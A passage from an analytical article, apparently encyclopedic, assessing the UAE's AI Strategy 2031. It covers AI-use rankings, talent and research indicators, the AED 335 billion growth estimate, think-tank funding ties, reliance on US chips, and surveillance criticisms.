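No outside observer appears to have assessed Binghalib's statements by name. The closest is a brief on the UAE from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) draws on an interview with two members of the AI Office but does not mention Binghalib, the office's executive director.

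Binghalib said in Lucknow that digital skills could keep the UAE among the pioneers of AI, and the strategy aims for leadership by 2031. Outside measures differ on how close the country is to that goal. It leads the world in the share of people who use AI and attracts many AI workers for its size, but it has few researchers, and counts of leading models include hardly any from the UAE.

### Use of AI

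Microsoft publishes the main international ranking of AI use, based on the estimated share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the company starts with anonymised data that its software sends back, then adjusts for differences between countries in operating systems, devices, internet access and population. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reported the latest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, in September.

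| Period | UAE (first) | Singapore (second) | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 64.0% | 60.9% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 70.1% | 63.4% | 17.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 73.3% | 64.3% | 18.8% |

In *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, Jassem (2026) reported in September that the UAE's lead over Singapore had grown from less than one percentage point to nine in about a year. This is the best evidence that the country leads the world in any part of AI.

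Microsoft's measure of AI use is narrow because it counts a person who asked a chatbot one question the same as one who uses it all day at work. Microsoft also has to estimate the use that its software does not record, and it concedes that the metric is imperfect. The company's business interests in the UAE, including a partnership with the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and a role in training federal employees, are a reason for caution, though it applies the same method to every country.

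In a separate survey of employees, more than 80 per cent of those in the UAE said they used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, compared with 58 per cent worldwide, according to The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026). But India, China, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia also passed 80 per cent.

The survey results come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). However, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its figures for AI use across whole populations from Microsoft, so citing both sources for those figures counts one measurement twice. The report's text gives the UAE's figure as 54 per cent, but its chart gives 64.0. The 54 is probably a misprint, because the chart matches Microsoft's own figure.

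The reasons for the UAE's lead are less certain. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) links the success of the top countries to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government adoption. This fits Binghalib's case for a state that adopts AI early, but the report did not test what caused these countries to lead. Wealth explains part of the lead, since richer countries generally use more AI, but Stanford HAI found that the UAE's use is well above what its income would predict. The strategy may account for some of the difference, and so may the UAE's largely foreign population, many of whom moved there to work.

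### Talent, research and models

The UAE also does well at attracting AI workers. Using LinkedIn profiles, Stanford HAI reported a net inflow of 4.40 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, second only to Luxembourg's 5.23. Another chart in the same chapter puts the UAE's figure at 6.52, also the second highest. The share of the UAE's LinkedIn members with AI skills grew by 121 per cent between 2019 and 2025, the fastest rise of any country in the sample.

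That growth started from a low base. The UAE is not among the top 15 countries for the share itself, which range from 0.95 per cent in Cyprus to 2.10 per cent in Israel. In the UAE, the share is around 0.7 per cent for both men and women. LinkedIn data leave out people who don't use the site and rely on how members describe themselves.

Demand for AI workers in the UAE is above average. Khaleej Times' *UAE ranks among leading global AI hubs in AI Index 2026* (2026), a WAM story, said that the UAE was among the global leaders because 2.87 per cent of its job advertisements asked for AI skills. That description is generous but not false, since the UAE is seventh of the 22 places shown in the AI Index, behind places including Singapore (4.69 per cent), Canada and Poland.

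Research is weaker, mainly because the country is small. The AI Index uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies leading AI authors and inventors by their papers, datasets and models. Zeki counted 3,090 in the UAE in 2025, the lowest of 21 countries, compared with 220,520 in the United States, according to Stanford HAI. Per head, the UAE came 13th, just ahead of France. It also gained more of these people than it lost in 2025, while Canada, Germany and Singapore lost more than they gained. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the UAE ranked 14th for accepted papers in 2025, as Ray and colleagues report. These results are respectable for a country that began with almost no academic tradition, but they don't make it a world leader in research.

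The gap is wider in model building. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen for advances in performance, historical importance or citations. For 2025, the AI Index credits 50 of them to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The UAE is not on the chart, but it may still have produced a notable model, because the chart covers only selected places and leaves out at least six of the year's 95 models. The country does build models, such as Jais, but even one entry on the list would leave it far behind the leaders.

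Private investors put $4.24 billion into Emirati AI companies between 2013 and 2025, the 15th-highest total in the world. The United States total was $757 billion. These figures understate the UAE's position if they miss much of the state's spending, as they do in China.

Combined rankings can hide these differences. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*, which merges many indicators into one score, placed the UAE fifth of 36 countries in 2024. Officials and researchers still cite this result. Ray and colleagues, who cited it in May 2026, also report that Stanford ranks the UAE 22nd of 24 countries for concentration of AI talent. The fifth-place result is also out of date. The 2024 order was the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India and the UAE, but a later edition has India third, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks 3rd in AI Competitiveness*.

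### The AED 335 billion figure

The best-known number in Strategy 2031 is the AED 335 billion that AI could add to the economy. According to the strategy document, the UAE Government's own team calculated it. The team took the national accounts for each industry, reviewed what AI could already do, and worked out how much more each industry could produce if it automated as fully as possible. Total output would rise by 26 per cent, which implies a baseline economy of just under AED 1.3 trillion.

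The figure is therefore a ceiling rather than a forecast. It has no date and leaves out what slows automation, such as cost, regulation and a shortage of skilled staff. It also assumes the technology of about 2018. AI can now do far more, so the true ceiling may be higher.

The meaning of the AED 335 billion figure has changed as people have repeated it. In his foreword, Al Olama put "up to AED 335 billion in extra growth" in the same sentence as the 2031 goal, so that a theoretical maximum reads like something the strategy would deliver by then. Ray and colleagues go further by dropping "up to", calling the figure an "ambitious economic target" and projecting that AI "will add" the full amount.

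The government's estimate is also easy to confuse with a forecast by the consultancy PwC, which the government cites alongside it. PwC expected AI to contribute AED 353 billion, or 13.6 per cent, of the UAE's GDP by 2030. It projected yearly gains in productivity, whereas the government's team estimated the effect of particular technologies in each industry. The document calls the similarity of the two results "almost a coincidence", so they do not confirm each other.

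The government set out no method for measuring progress towards the AED 335 billion, and neither Ray and colleagues nor the AI Index measures it. This would be hard because economists would have to estimate how much each industry would have produced without AI. Stanford HAI describes the evidence on AI and productivity across whole economies as "early and mixed", even for countries that researchers have studied more closely than the UAE.

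The UAE's Digital Economy Strategy aims to double the digital economy's share of GDP from 10 per cent in 2022 to 20 per cent in 2032. Ray and colleagues describe this as a target for AI's share of GDP, but the country could meet it through telecommunications and online shopping with little help from AI.

### Favourable assessments and their funding

The Atlantic Council's brief is the fullest outside assessment. Ray and colleagues scored the UAE out of five on each of five pillars: strategic vision, governance, human capital, innovation and industrial capacity. Each pillar's score is an average of narrower scores that combine international rankings with the researchers' own judgement. The UAE received 17.5 out of 25, which makes it an "advanced" AI power, one class below "frontier". Its average of 3.5 per pillar is halfway between "moderate" and "strong". The brief was the first in a planned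 series, so readers could not compare the UAE's score with any other country's.

Observers who praise the strategy mostly cite its speed and coordination. Ray and colleagues argue that long-term planning has aligned government agencies and reassured investors, and that new posts such as the AI minister and chief AI officers have helped a small country act quickly. They call the result one of the most "coherent and ambitious" AI playbooks among emerging economies.

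The UAE's ambassador to the United States, Yousef Al Otaiba, quoted this verdict in Washington a day after the brief came out. UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026) records his wording as "one of the most ambitious AI playbooks among emerging economies", which differs slightly from the original but is close in meaning. He added that the verdict might be an understatement, and did not mention the score or the criticisms.

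Google paid for the brief and also runs a training scheme with the UAE, which Ray and colleagues describe as part of the country's work on skills. The centre that published the brief receives money from the UAE embassy for other work. The Atlantic Council discloses all of this and says the embassy's support is independent of the brief. The researchers also criticised the UAE, so the funding is no reason to dismiss their work. But the ambassador quoted a body that his own embassy helps to fund, and he did not mention this in his speech.

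A second favourable report has closer ties to the state. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *The Artificial Intelligence SMEs Ecosystem in the UAE* calls the country "a top-tier global AI nation", citing its fifth place in Stanford's ranking and 13th place in an Oxford index of government AI readiness. The school is a Dubai institution named after the prime minister who launched the strategy, and Google's charitable arm supported the study. The report's judgement carries less weight than the two rankings, which outsiders produced.

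### American chips and foreign staff

American politicians fear that advanced technology sold to the UAE will reach China. Ray and colleagues write that G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed Huawei equipment from its data centres after pressure from the White House in 2023. But Lunate, a separate company with the same chairman, took over G42's China fund. In July 2024 the heads of two US House committees warned that American technology could still end up with the Chinese Communist Party.

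The other worry is that the UAE depends on the United States. Its largest AI project, a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus, relies on American companies and on chips that need US export approval. A change in US policy could delay the whole plan.

Al Otaiba's speech in May is the closest thing to an official reply. He said that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and not hedging, that the first advanced chips had arrived, and that both governments actively oversaw the security arrangements. This assurance addresses the American worry directly but doesn't prove it unfounded. That commitment to American technology also makes the second worry worse, because a country that has chosen not to diversify has fewer options if its supplier changes its policy.

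The conflict that began in February 2026 added a physical risk, as Iran threatened the UAE's AI infrastructure. Ray and colleagues recommend investing in data centres outside the region and protecting those at home. Al Otaiba accepted the advice about protection. He said the government was reviewing its data centres and energy plants and would "harden what needs hardening", but he did not mention building elsewhere as a safeguard. He also did not respond to their concern about water, which data centres need for cooling and which the UAE uses a lot of energy to desalinate.

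The criticism about staff concerns the same workers who raise the UAE's talent rankings. Foreigners make up 89 per cent of the population, and Ray and colleagues warn that the country could lose its AI specialists if it doesn't do enough to keep them or if other countries compete harder. The government has responded by making visas easier to get, including one that lets skilled workers sponsor themselves instead of depending on an employer. Such visas probably help, but workers who can easily move to the UAE can also easily leave, so the high rate of inflow is a poor guide to how many specialists the country will still have in ten years.

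### Surveillance and public scrutiny

Al Khatib (2024) makes the most fundamental criticism in *Beyond Techwashing*, a chapter published by the AI Now Institute. Al Khatib describes the UAE's AI policy as a "security regime" and the country's talk of an "AI economy" as a self-fulfilling vision, in which the state puts AI at the centre of the economy. The chapter's opening wrongly attributes the strategy's foreword to Sheikh Mohammed and calls him the AI minister; Al Olama wrote the foreword and holds that post. The error is a reason to check the chapter's details, though it does not refute the argument.

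Gaps in UAE law give some support to concerns about surveillance. Ray and colleagues say that the spread of biometric and other AI systems has made privacy rules more important, yet the main privacy law does not cover government data. They also cite the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American group that assesses countries' AI policies against democratic values. Its 2026 index puts the UAE in "Tier 4" because the country has no laws on algorithmic transparency and little independent oversight. These gaps would make it hard for outsiders to find out if officials misused AI to watch people, but they do not prove that officials do so.

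Ray and colleagues see weak scrutiny as a downside of the government's speed. The government can create a new post or programme within weeks, which leaves less room for public debate, and it has no means of enforcing its ethical guidelines. They recommend open consultation with industry and civil society, along with enforceable transparency rules. Al Otaiba said in his speech that the UAE was willing "to be held accountable", but he was describing oversight of American chips by two governments. He did not mention surveillance or oversight by the UAE's public.

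In *How the UAE Is Betting Big on AI*, Liloia interprets the country's investment as a bid for soft power, which could bring the kind of influence that oil once did. The government would be unlikely to deny that it wants soft power, since the strategy's first objective is to build a reputation as an AI destination. But that objective also gives it a reason to publicise its successes and keep quiet about its failures, which makes independent figures more valuable.

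In the strategy, the government praised Singapore's "Smart Nation" campaign for backing up its brand with regular, substantive indicators of progress. Ray and colleagues report that subcommittees of the UAE's AI and Blockchain Council review progress at annual meetings, which could produce such indicators. They cite no results from those meetings, and rely instead on international rankings and the AI Office's own count of chief AI officers.
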